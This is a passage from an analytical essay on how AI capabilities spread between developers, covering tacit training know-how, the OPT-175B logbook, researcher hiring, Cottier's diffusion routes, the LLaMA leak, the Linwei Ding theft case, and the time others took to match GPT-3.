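Iraq's programme, which international inspectors examined after the 1991 Gulf War, fits the theory better. Iraq had money, published science and a good deal of equipment from Western suppliers, but still had no bomb after about fifteen years. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had destroyed its most likely source of plutonium, but a shortage of skilled staff also held back its uranium production and weapon design.

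### Countries that managed without help

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the main case on the other side. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he looked at 21 centrifuge programmes and found that 14 countries had succeeded with few people and modest technical resources. He concluded that many or most developing countries could now do the same. The basic design dates from the 1960s and has hardly changed, while most countries' general engineering ability has kept improving.

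An American experiment in the 1960s pointed the same way. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a design, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* suggests. They could describe tests in writing, and anonymous weapons designers would work out the results. This shows that newcomers can design a weapon on paper, but not that they could have manufactured one, which is where most programmes ran into trouble.

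Kemp's count weakens any hope that tacit knowledge will keep a technology scarce for good, though it does not directly contradict a claim about bomb design, since his centrifuges make the material for a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept much of this themselves. They point out that knowing something can be done encourages people to persist, and that workers can gain many of the relevant skills in neighbouring industries such as civilian nuclear power. They compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a system down.

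The same reasoning applies to AI, except that the frontier keeps moving. Matching GPT-3 is a fixed target, like building the 1960s centrifuge, and gets easier as more engineers learn the necessary skills. But people working at the frontier keep running into problems that nobody elsewhere has yet had to solve.

### What language-model engineers know

Papers on language models usually report the settings that worked, but they include much less about how the team found them or what it did when the training run was failing.

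When a model's error suddenly jumps partway through training, the cause may be a damaged chip returning wrong numbers, a batch of junk text, adjustments to the weights that are too large, or a value that exceeds what the number format can hold. These causes can look the same on a graph, but each has its own remedy. The team could investigate all of them while thousands of chips sit idle. An engineer who has seen similar failures will usually have a good guess about where to look first and a sense of when the run will recover if left alone.

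Choosing the training data also takes judgement. A team has to decide how much of it should be code, mathematics or ordinary web pages, and how often to repeat the best material. It can compare mixtures on small models, but the best mixture for a small model may not be the best for one a hundred times larger. A paper can report the final percentages, but another team with different data and aims still has to judge which of them apply.

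The most valuable skill may be deciding which experiments to run. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that GPT-3 cost $12 million for the final training run alone and $49 million including preliminary experiments and failed attempts. His corresponding estimates for Meta's OPT-175B were $1.7 million and $6 million. If these rough figures are right, both teams spent about three-quarters of their computation on work other than the final run. A researcher who can tell in advance that half of the planned experiments will be uninformative saves a great deal of money, but papers rarely include her reasons for skipping them.

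Cottier estimated that the core team for a GPT-3-like model needed a combined total of at least two years of experience in training language models with billions of parameters. Four people with six months each would qualify, provided their experience included making training efficient and finding faults at that scale. OpenAI's core team for GPT-3 had 25 people, and Meta's for OPT-175B had 11.

He also considered how far money could replace skill. A developer with about $10 million (range $3–30 million) for computation could afford failed attempts and inefficient training, and would need only about four people with two years of such experience between them. With about $2 million (range $0.5–5 million), it would have to get nearly everything right, which he thought only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the talent and hardware to do. These estimates rest on his judgement of a handful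 of projects.

Salaries are a poor measure of how much this experience matters. Cottier put the wages for an average project at $1.7 million, about a sixteenth of its computing costs, yet he ranked expertise as the second-biggest obstacle after compute. His wage figure left out the cost of finding and attracting the right people, and in 2020 few people had trained a model the size of GPT-3. Many more have since done so, and a new team could now meet his expertise requirement for a GPT-3-like model much more easily.

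### The OPT-175B logbook

The log that Meta's engineers kept while training OPT-175B is an unusual record of this know-how. They noted daily what went wrong on the run's 992 chips and what they tried next, and Meta published the log with the model. *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports that over about two months, hardware failures led the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than a hundred machines.

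The run also became unstable, with errors that grew when they should have fallen. The engineers found they could often rescue it by restarting from an earlier saved copy and making smaller adjustments to the weights. Two other measurements tended to go wrong at about the same time as the error, so they chose copies where one was still normal and after which the other would begin to fall. At one stage they switched to a simpler training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back.

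Before the logbook came out, a newcomer would have needed to know someone on such a project to learn most of this. Afterwards, anyone could read that large runs crash constantly, that a crash doesn't mean the whole design is wrong, and which remedies one competent team had tried. Publishing the logbook began to turn this relational knowledge into an artifact. The logbook also includes failures, which researchers have little reason to publish, even though knowing about them can save the next team from repeating them.

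A logbook helps less with problems its writers never had. The OPT team's rule for choosing a restart point came from training one model on one set of machines. A reader can copy the rule, but has to judge whether a different model is failing for the same reason. The K2 Team's log, from a much later run, has the same limit. Reading several logs would probably improve a newcomer's guesses, much as case reports help a medical student who has seen few patients.

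### Hiring

Few developers publish such logs, so know-how spreads mostly when people change jobs. Without stealing any files, a new employee can answer questions that her old employer's papers didn't cover, suggest what to try when a run is failing, and explain which ideas her former colleagues tried and abandoned.

What companies pay to hire researchers suggests how highly they value tacit knowledge. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, the laboratory's chief scientist. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta executives disputed how widely it had made such offers.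 High pay is weak evidence that companies value tacit knowledge in particular, since they may also want a researcher's future ideas, or want to keep those ideas from a rival.

Researchers also return to laboratories they have left. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left OpenAI to help found Thinking Machines Lab, then went back in January 2026. Because researchers move so often, a leading American laboratory probably can't keep a general method of working to itself for long.

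Researchers who move between countries also take know-how with them, though China now depends on such moves less than many people assume. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers who had written papers for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China. Chinese companies also continue to recruit from American ones. In December 2025 Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist.

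Employers and governments have tried to slow these moves. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used contracts that kept some British staff from joining a competitor for up to a year, during which the company still paid them. Nearly all such clauses are void in California, where most of the leading American laboratories have their headquarters. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they might reveal secrets.

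A year's delay best protects knowledge that goes out of date quickly, such as which experiments a rival is running now. It does much less to protect the general skill of running a large training project, which stays useful for longer. American policy has in some ways worked against the country's interest in attracting people with this skill. In September 2025 the government imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use, making it more expensive for American companies to hire them.

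### Can AI agents supply the know-how?

If software can fill the gaps in a paper, a developer may need fewer experienced people. Researchers have tested whether AI agents can reproduce research from a description of it.

In *PaperBench* (2025), Giulio Starace, Oliver Jaffe, Dane Sherburn and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Each agent had to write the code and run the experiments without seeing the original code. The team divided the work into 8,316 small requirements, with help from the papers' authors, and scored each agent on how many it met. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, doctoral students in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 27%. The model was ahead in the first hours, but the students kept improving and overtook it.

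The team also supplied a sheet of clarifications for each paper, because a good researcher could not have reproduced some results from the text alone. The benchmark therefore measures what an agent can do after someone has supplied some of the missing details.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), by Bingchen Zhao, Despoina Magka, Minqi Jiang and colleagues, varied the description given to AI agents. It used a public contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible. Each agent received the code for one record and had to match the next record's improvement in speed. Some agents received no hints, while others received an outline of the code, an explanation in words, a short paper on the method, or a combination of these.

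Without hints, the agents recovered less than a fifth of the speedup that the human programmers had achieved. Even with the fullest hints, the best agent recovered less than half. Better descriptions helped, as one would expect if much of the missing knowledge was relational. The remaining gap is harder to interpret, because the agents may have lacked know-how that the hints left out, or they may have been poor at writing and correcting this kind of code.

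Both experiments used models that newer ones have far surpassed, so the scores are little evidence of what agents can do in late 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the difficulty has shifted from getting experiments to run to deciding which experiments would answer the question.

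Capable agents therefore probably already replace some experienced people, mainly for programming and routine fault-finding. The overnight rebuild of Claude Code's harness is an example. Once a team publishes a logbook, other developers can train models on it, and an agent can then suggest its remedies to someone who has never heard of the logbook. Collins found that only people who had built the laser could teach others to build it. An agent may be a partial exception, since it can run small experiments and learn from the results.

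Agents have less opportunity to learn how to do large training runs, because they can't practise on them cheaply and the leading developers keep most of their records private. Good agents should make it much easier for a small team to do what others have already written about. For problems that first appear at the frontier, the team would still want someone who has worked there, and the developers with the best records for training their own agents already have such people.

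### What a finished model passes on

A trained model is hard to classify as either tacit or explicit knowledge. Its weights are a list of symbols that anyone can copy, so they look explicit by MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition. But the model's quality depends partly on how well its makers judged which text to include and when to restart a training run, and they may never have written those judgements down.

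One British laboratory in Collins's study failed to build a TEA laser and bought a finished one from a Canadian firm. It then had a beam for its experiments and benefited from everything the makers had learned about electrodes and wiring, but it still couldn't build a laser itself. Similarly, someone who downloads Kimi K3 benefits from its developer's choices in every answer, but doesn't gain the experience they would need if a model they were training failed halfway through.

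The parallel with lasers is imperfect because a language model, unlike a laser, can help someone build another one by writing training code and suggesting reasons for a fault. Its help depends on its training data. It may give good general advice on unstable training runs, because many people have written about them, but no reliable account of its own training, because developers seldom include their internal records in the data. The model's holder therefore gets a capable assistant with broad knowledge of published methods, but still has to hire people who know the unpublished ones or run the experiments again.

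## The routes by which artifacts change hands

Kimi K3 spread because its developer put the weights online, but an actor can also get a model by stealing it or by building another that does the same job. Cottier called these routes *diffusion mechanisms* and defined a mechanism as the final means by which an actor acquires an artifact that somebody else already had. The word "final" excludes anything that only helped the actor acquire it. If a university trains its own version of a model on chips that a company lent it for free, the mechanism is replication, and the loan is what Cottier called an accelerating factor.

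The table gives his six routes, sorted by whether the owner consented and whether the new holder gets a copy or has to rebuild.

| Route | How the actor acquires the artifact | Did the owner consent? | Copy or rebuild? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The original authors make it public, or allow someone else to | Yes | Copy |
| Leak | Someone makes it public without the permission of all the original authors | No | Copy |
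| Theft | The actor takes the artifact, or information about it, for example by hacking or spying | No | Copy |
| Extortion | The actor threatens the holder until the holder hands it over | Only under threat | Copy |
| Replication | The actor trains a model from random starting weights, with the same architecture as a particular existing model, intending to match it, and gets within two percentage points on the benchmarks that both have taken | Usually not asked | Rebuild |
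| Incremental research | The actor makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better artifact | Usually not asked | Rebuild |

An owner can try to prevent copying by guarding its files. It has less power over rebuilding, because the other actor doesn't need those files. The most the owner can do is withhold information that would make the work easier. Rebuilding costs far more than copying, but it leaves the actor with staff who have trained a model.

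Cottier admitted that his two-point limit for replication was somewhat arbitrary. He chose it partly because Meta described OPT-175B as "comparable" to GPT-3. A two-point gap can also mean different things on different tests. A model that scores 48% where the original scored 50% makes 4% more mistakes, while one that scores 95% against 97% makes two-thirds more. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a faithful replica could fall outside the limit by chance.

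Cottier did not claim that his list was complete, and it leaves out private deals. In September 2020, for example, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft and gave it access to the model itself, while other customers had to use the API. Microsoft received a copy with OpenAI's consent, but OpenAI did not publish the model. Accidental releases are also hard to classify. Anthropic released the Claude Code source itself, so no outsider broke an agreement, but it makes most sense to count this as a leak because the company plainly didn't mean to publish the code.

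### When two groups find the same thing

In December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted a paper on the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and to generate new examples like it. About four weeks later, three researchers at DeepMind posted essentially the same method, which they had developed independently.

Cottier calls this *multiple discovery*. It isn't diffusion, because neither group got the method from the other. But it matters a lot for judging what publication changed. If Kingma and Welling had not published, everyone else would have had the method about four weeks later. If no other group had been close, withholding the method might have delayed others by years. The effect of publishing an idea is therefore the time between its publication and when others would have found it anyway. Cottier guesses that this gap was about six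 months for the insights in OpenAI's GPT-3 and scaling-law papers.

Owners rarely know this interval when they have to decide, because they can't see how close their rivals are. Discoveries are also seldom fully independent. Two teams may have read the same earlier papers, and a rumour that a method works can be enough to make another team try it.

### What happens to a published model

An open-weight release on Hugging Face is a folder containing the model's weights, configuration, licence and *model card*, a page describing the model and its intended uses. Anyone who downloads the folder can change the model and upload the result under their own name. Common changes are quantizing the model, fine-tuning it or merging it with a related one.

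Users can also train an *adapter*, a small file of extra numbers that changes how the model behaves. Suppose one part of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. A common kind of adapter keeps these weights fixed and trains two thinner grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original grid. The thinner grids hold 65,536 numbers in total, 0.4% as many as the original. An adapter is therefore inexpensive to train and quick to share, but it can't be used without the original model.

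People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from, and these links form family trees. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg used these trees to study 1.86 million models on the site. They borrowed methods from evolutionary biology and treated the details in each model's card and metadata as inherited traits. Models in the same family resembled each other. But two models with the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and its child, because users changed the parent quickly and in similar directions. For instance, models that could handle many languages tended to have descendants listed as English-only.

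Descendant models also tended to carry more permissive licences than the models they came from, often in breach of the original terms. Limits on commercial use are therefore easily lost. Someone who downloads a modified copy of a modified copy may find a licence that doesn't mention these limits, and may break them without knowing. Model cards became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text, so the first developer's warnings can disappear too.

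The real family trees are probably larger than the study found, because it could only follow links that uploaders declared and could not count modified copies that people kept private.

Copies and derivatives of a model remain after its owner deletes the original. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its models from Hugging Face, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. Other users soon re-uploaded the model from their own copies.

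### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 was more than ten times larger. Researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights. Meta approved applications case by case and licensed the weights for non-commercial use only.

About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which shares files by having each downloader pass pieces on to others. A torrent has no central server for an owner to shut down. Another person then proposed on Meta's code page that the company add the torrent link to its instructions. In 2022, Cottier had described a hypothetical leak in which someone gets a model's weights by agreeing not to publish them, then publishes them anyway.

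Other developers quickly built on LLaMA. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could run a compressed version of the model on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, the smallest LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained it on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model, and the project cost less than $600. At the end of March a group from several American universities released Vicuna, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. To respect Meta's licence, the group published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. Anyone who had the original weights, including from the torrent, could add these differences to them to get a working model.

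Meta sent takedown requests for some pages that helped people download the weights. In July 2023 it released the successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most businesses could use.

The leak probably changed less than the speed of these events suggests. University researchers could apply to Meta for the weights, so a project like Alpaca didn't need a leak. The leak let hobbyists and companies outside Meta's programme do the same work. Without it, they wouldn't have had to wait long for a similar model. In May the company MosaicML published MPT-7B, which it said matched the smallest LLaMA model, and Llama 2 came four and a half months after the torrent. But excitement over the leaked model may have encouraged both releases, in which case the wait would have been longer without the leak.

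### Stealing documents

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involves technical documents and not a trained model. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. According to the indictment, he pasted their contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which helped him escape notice. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that lets them communicate and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

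While he was doing this, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China promoting the company, so that he would appear to be at work.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions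 stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison.

The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan) and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

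Ding took exact copies of Google documents describing a supercomputer, but Zhisuan would still have needed chips, money and engineers to build one. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a document he circulated in 2023 claimed experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In Cottier's terms, only the documents had spread by theft. If Zhisuan had built an equivalent platform, the route would have been rebuilding, with the stolen files as an accelerating factor.

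Information can also get out without anyone taking a file. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) counted 44 ways an adversary could obtain a developer's algorithmic insights. The experts they consulted thought that methods relying on people were highly feasible even for weak adversaries. Some of these methods don't fit well into Cottier's list. If an engineer tells a friend at a rival company how her team stabilised a training run, this isn't a leak by his definition, because she hasn't made anything public, and the friend may not have been spying.

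In October 2026 the Justice Department charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at OpenAI, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that a Saudi royal had been trying to recruit him for a new AI company. The allegations concern conversations and internal documents, not model weights, and no court has tested them yet.

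### Stolen weights, and threats

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by an international group of researchers, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

An AI model can spread through a theft followed by a leak. In October 2022 NovelAI, a small company that sells an anime image generator, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories. A torrent containing its models was soon circulating, and hobbyists merged them into many others. The leak spread the models much further than the theft did. But NovelAI had built its generator on Stable Diffusion, which was already public, so the thief did not get anything close to a frontier model.

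As of December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a theft of frontier model weights. This claim is tentative because reports of a breach can take months to confirm or dismiss. The lack of a confirmed theft also doesn't mean that the weights are safe. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could reliably keep out the most skilled state hackers.

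A lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. An owner who does notice has commercial reasons to say little, and a spy service that took the file has strong reasons to stay silent. Cottier was 80% confident that publication, replication and incremental research were the most common and important routes in his case studies, but he warned that his methods were biased towards finding them.

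Extortion is rarer still in the public record, and there is no well-known case involving model weights. The nearest parallel is from early 2022, when the hacking group Lapsus$ stole files from Nvidia and threatened to publish them unless the company made its graphics drivers open source. A government could similarly threaten to shut a developer out of its market unless the developer handed over a model, though people would disagree about whether to call that extortion or regulation.

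### Four actors and one model

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, describes its training in a paper and sells access to it through an API. A hospital downloads the weights. A university follows the paper to train its own model, which scores within two points of the original. A start-up sends the model a million questions and trains a new model on the answers, which is a form of distillation. A bank only pays to send queries through the API.

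The hospital has clearly acquired the artifact. The university has too, by the functional test, although it holds none of the company's files. Whether the start-up has acquired it depends on how closely its model matches the original's performance. The model may do as well as the original on the kinds of question the start-up asked and much worse on others. Cottier would call this replication if the start-up used the same architecture, began from random weights and came close enough to the original across the shared benchmarks. The bank has not acquired the artifact, even if its customers get the same answers as the hospital's patients.

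If the company later deletes the weights, retracts the paper and closes the API, the hospital can still run its copy but will get no more updates or fixes. The university loses almost nothing, and its staff still know how to train another model. The start-up keeps what it has built but can't collect new answers to improve it. The bank loses the service at once and keeps only the answers it has saved.

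An actor has acquired an artifact when it has something that does roughly the same job and can keep using it if the owner objects. The bank meets only the first condition. While the API works, it serves the bank's purposes as well as a copy would, and perhaps better, since the company maintains it. But unlike the other three, the bank can't continue without the company's cooperation.

### Telling spread from ordinary progress

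The functional test works well when an actor copies a file or sets out to match a particular model, but less well for incremental research. Kimi K3 can do nearly anything that GPT-3 could, so by this test GPT-3 has spread to Moonshot. That may be true, but it is little evidence that Moonshot got anything from OpenAI. If every later and better model counts as an acquisition of the earlier ones, diffusion becomes hard to distinguish from general progress in the field.

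The falling need for computation adds to the problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old model with about an eighth of the original computation. The improvements could come from the model's maker, other groups' papers or the developer's own research, and will usually come partly from each.

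Separating these requires asking whether the second actor would have built its model by the same date if the first had kept both its work and the news of it secret. Sometimes there is evidence, such as when a developer reuses another's architecture and settings, cites its paper as the reason for starting, or describes its decisions in interviews. Cottier looked for such evidence for each project and tried to judge how far it had drawn directly on GPT-3 and how far it had reached similar results from earlier research. Companies now publish less about their methods than they did then, which makes this harder to judge.

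Cottier counted incremental research even though he knew it doesn't strictly pass the same artifact from one actor to another. He reasoned that an actor that can improve on a model could probably also replicate it, even if it never does. The dates of such improvements are therefore evidence, though weaker evidence, of how soon others could have made a replica. He also counted it because large models were becoming so expensive that few groups tried to replicate them exactly. A study of exact replicas alone would have missed the developers with the most resources, who had little reason to rebuild an old model.

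This is a good reason to include incremental research when the question is who has a capability, but not when a developer is deciding whether to withhold a paper. If five others later build comparable models, some of them would probably have done so without reading the paper, so counting all five as cases of diffusion would exaggerate what secrecy could have prevented.

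## How long it took others to match GPT-3 and the first reasoning models

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. DeepMind had trained a better model by December, but no one offered outside researchers the weights of a similar model until May 2022.

In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier tried to explain both dates. He spent about 500 hours on it, mostly between April and August 2022, and interviewed or emailed about 30 people, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it used all its parameters for every token, learned by predicting the next token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Seven of the nine models he studied qualified, including GPT-3.

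Many of Cottier's estimates span a factor of ten, and some rest on one expert's remark or on his own intuition. All of his cases are also language models. In a later comment, he guessed that if these cases did not generalise as he had assumed, his probabilities for broader claims would change by about 20 percentage points on average.

### From Gopher to OPT-175B

| Date | Model and developer | Who could get the weights at first |
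|---|---|---|
| December 2020 (training finished) | Gopher, DeepMind | Nobody outside |
| May 2021 | HyperClova, Naver (South Korea) | Nobody outside |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo, AI21 Labs (Israel) | Nobody outside; API access only |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI (smaller and weaker than GPT-3) | Anyone |
| April 2022 | PaLM, Google | Nobody outside |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B, Meta | Researchers, on request |
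| July 2022 | BLOOM, an international research project | Anyone |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B, Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | Researchers, on request |

DeepMind's seven months is the shortest gap in the study, but it is measured from the publication of the GPT-3 paper to the end of Gopher's training. DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so anyone relying on public announcements would have thought it was a year and a half behind. OpenAI had also kept its model quiet, and Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that it finished training GPT-3 about seven months before the paper came out. If so, DeepMind finished training its model about 14 months after OpenAI did.

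OpenAI and DeepMind both seem to have waited to publish, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thought OpenAI could have finished its paper four months sooner, and DeepMind nine months sooner.

Meta was the first developer to set out to copy GPT-3 and announce that it had succeeded, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people (range 200–3,000) had the publication record required to request the weights of Meta's model.

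OPT-175B scored an average of about two points below GPT-3 on the 14 benchmarks with results for both, just within Cottier's limit for a replica. Cottier later wrote that he probably wouldn't class it as a successful replication if he were starting the project again. He also came to think that BLOOM was significantly worse than GPT-3. If his later assessment is right, outsiders waited more than 23 months for a model as good as GPT-3 that they could run themselves. GLM-130B, which he thought was probably better than GPT-3, arrived after 26 months, and Meta's LLaMA after 33.

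### Why the copy was cheaper

Cottier's estimates for the two projects, with 90% ranges in brackets, are as follows.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All computation, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

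Most of the fall in cost came from better chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, which can perform up to 125 trillion operations per second. Meta used the newer A100, which can perform up to 312 trillion. No training run keeps its chips fully busy, and the reported share of peak speed was 21% for GPT-3 and 47% for OPT-175B. Dividing GPT-3's computation by the speed that each project achieved gives the chip time needed:

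V100: 3.1 × 10²³ ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.21) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 3.3 million hours

A100: 3.1 × 10²³ ÷ (3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.47) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁹ seconds, or 590,000 hours

Google's cloud service charged similar prices for the two chips in 2022. If each chip cost $3 an hour, the runs would cost about $10 million and $1.8 million, close to Cottier's estimates. The A100 also has up to 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with the V100's 32, so a large model fits on fewer chips. Better software probably explains some of the rise from 21% to 47%, though developers may measure this share in different ways.

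The estimates of total computation are less reliable. Based on his intuition and one researcher's opinion, Cottier assumed that a project uses about three times as much computation as its final run (range two to five). EleutherAI used only about a third of its computation for GPT-NeoX-20B on preliminary work, but its members had already trained similar smaller models, and one member thought the team had probably been a bit lucky.

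A developer that waited two years could therefore do the final training run for about a seventh of the price, without any new ideas about model design. Every developer can eventually get this kind of saving, but one that waits for it can't be among the first.

### What held other developers back

Compute was the biggest obstacle to developing GPT-3-like models. Each developer needed roughly $1–10 million for it, and Cottier estimated that it made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries (range 64–98%).

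In 2021, Huawei and its partners published PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model with about 200 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. They trained it with only about a sixth as much computation as GPT-3, and Cottier was 90% confident that it was clearly worse. The developers may have run out of money, but he thought it about equally likely that they had run out of time or met a technical fault they couldn't fix.

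The second obstacle was expertise, especially in engineering. A researcher who trained language models at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that universities struggle to hire engineers to write the necessary code. Doctoral students don't usually learn how to split a training run across many machines, and this skill does little for their academic careers. Only laboratories with teams of ten or more had succeeded, with the possible exception of BLOOM, which drew on many outside volunteers.

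Cottier was 85% confident that no university, volunteer group, very small company or state laboratory had publicly built a GPT-3-like model on its own in the two years after GPT-3's release. Every known case involved a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital.

EleutherAI's attempt to replicate GPT-3 is doubtful evidence for these barriers. The group ended up with GPT-NeoX-20B, which has about a ninth as many parameters. Cottier counts this as a failed replication and blames a lack of chips, because the group's sponsor had a limited budget and chips were in short supply. But EleutherAI may have been able to replicate GPT-3 and chosen not to. In that case, the smaller model reflects the group's priorities, and Cottier has one fewer example of the cost of compute stopping capable people.

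Both accounts may be partly true. Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, estimated a 40–50% chance that the group had enough talent and lacked only compute. Cottier thought this was too high because a full-sized run would have brought new problems, but he still put the chance above 20%. A volunteer group might also decide against a replica because it would use all the chips a sponsor was willing to lend. In that case, it is hard to say whether the group was unable to build the replica or chose not to.

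The same doubt applies to the 23-month figure. Meta's project took only about 78 days, so most of that time passed before Meta had started. The companies that could afford to copy GPT-3 mostly preferred to build something larger, better or in another language, since a copy of a known model attracts little attention. The date of the first exact replica is therefore a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to match. Gopher is better evidence of what a strong developer could do, because DeepMind was trying to build the best model it could.

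### What helped them

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the most important factor in speeding up others' efforts to match it. The GPT-3 paper drew little notice at first. OpenAI had deliberately made it dull, and didn't publish the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. For about six weeks, web searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, after people with early access to the API posted examples on Twitter of the model writing working software.

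Sponsored compute came second. CoreWeave, which was starting a cloud-computing business, let EleutherAI use its chips for free because it wanted to test them and learn what language-model training required. French state research agencies contributed about €3 million to train BLOOM on a public supercomputer. This support brought groups with little money roughly to where the leading developers had been in 2020, but the leaders had advanced since then. Open-source training tools came third.

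DeepMind and Google already had chips, engineers and data, so they didn't need gifts or tools from others. In the Rethink Priorities study, Cottier concludes that they hadn't realized that models like GPT-3 were very useful, and that making language models larger would improve them predictably. Once they saw what GPT-3 could do, they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM.

His interviews give this conclusion some support. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told him that DeepMind had already begun to scale up its language models, but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but she didn't know whether building one would have been a priority.

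Cottier also tried to estimate how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than people in the field would have expected. He used three methods. Extending the average trend in training computation put a model of GPT-3's size 25 months later. Allowing for the fact that the largest models often used about ten times more computation than the trend reduced this to 2 months. A remark by one researcher suggested 12 months. He gave these figures weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

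0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The first two methods give such different estimates that the answer depends mostly on how much weight each method gets. He estimated that GPT-3 sped up the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, and used that figure to guess when others would have made the same discovery.

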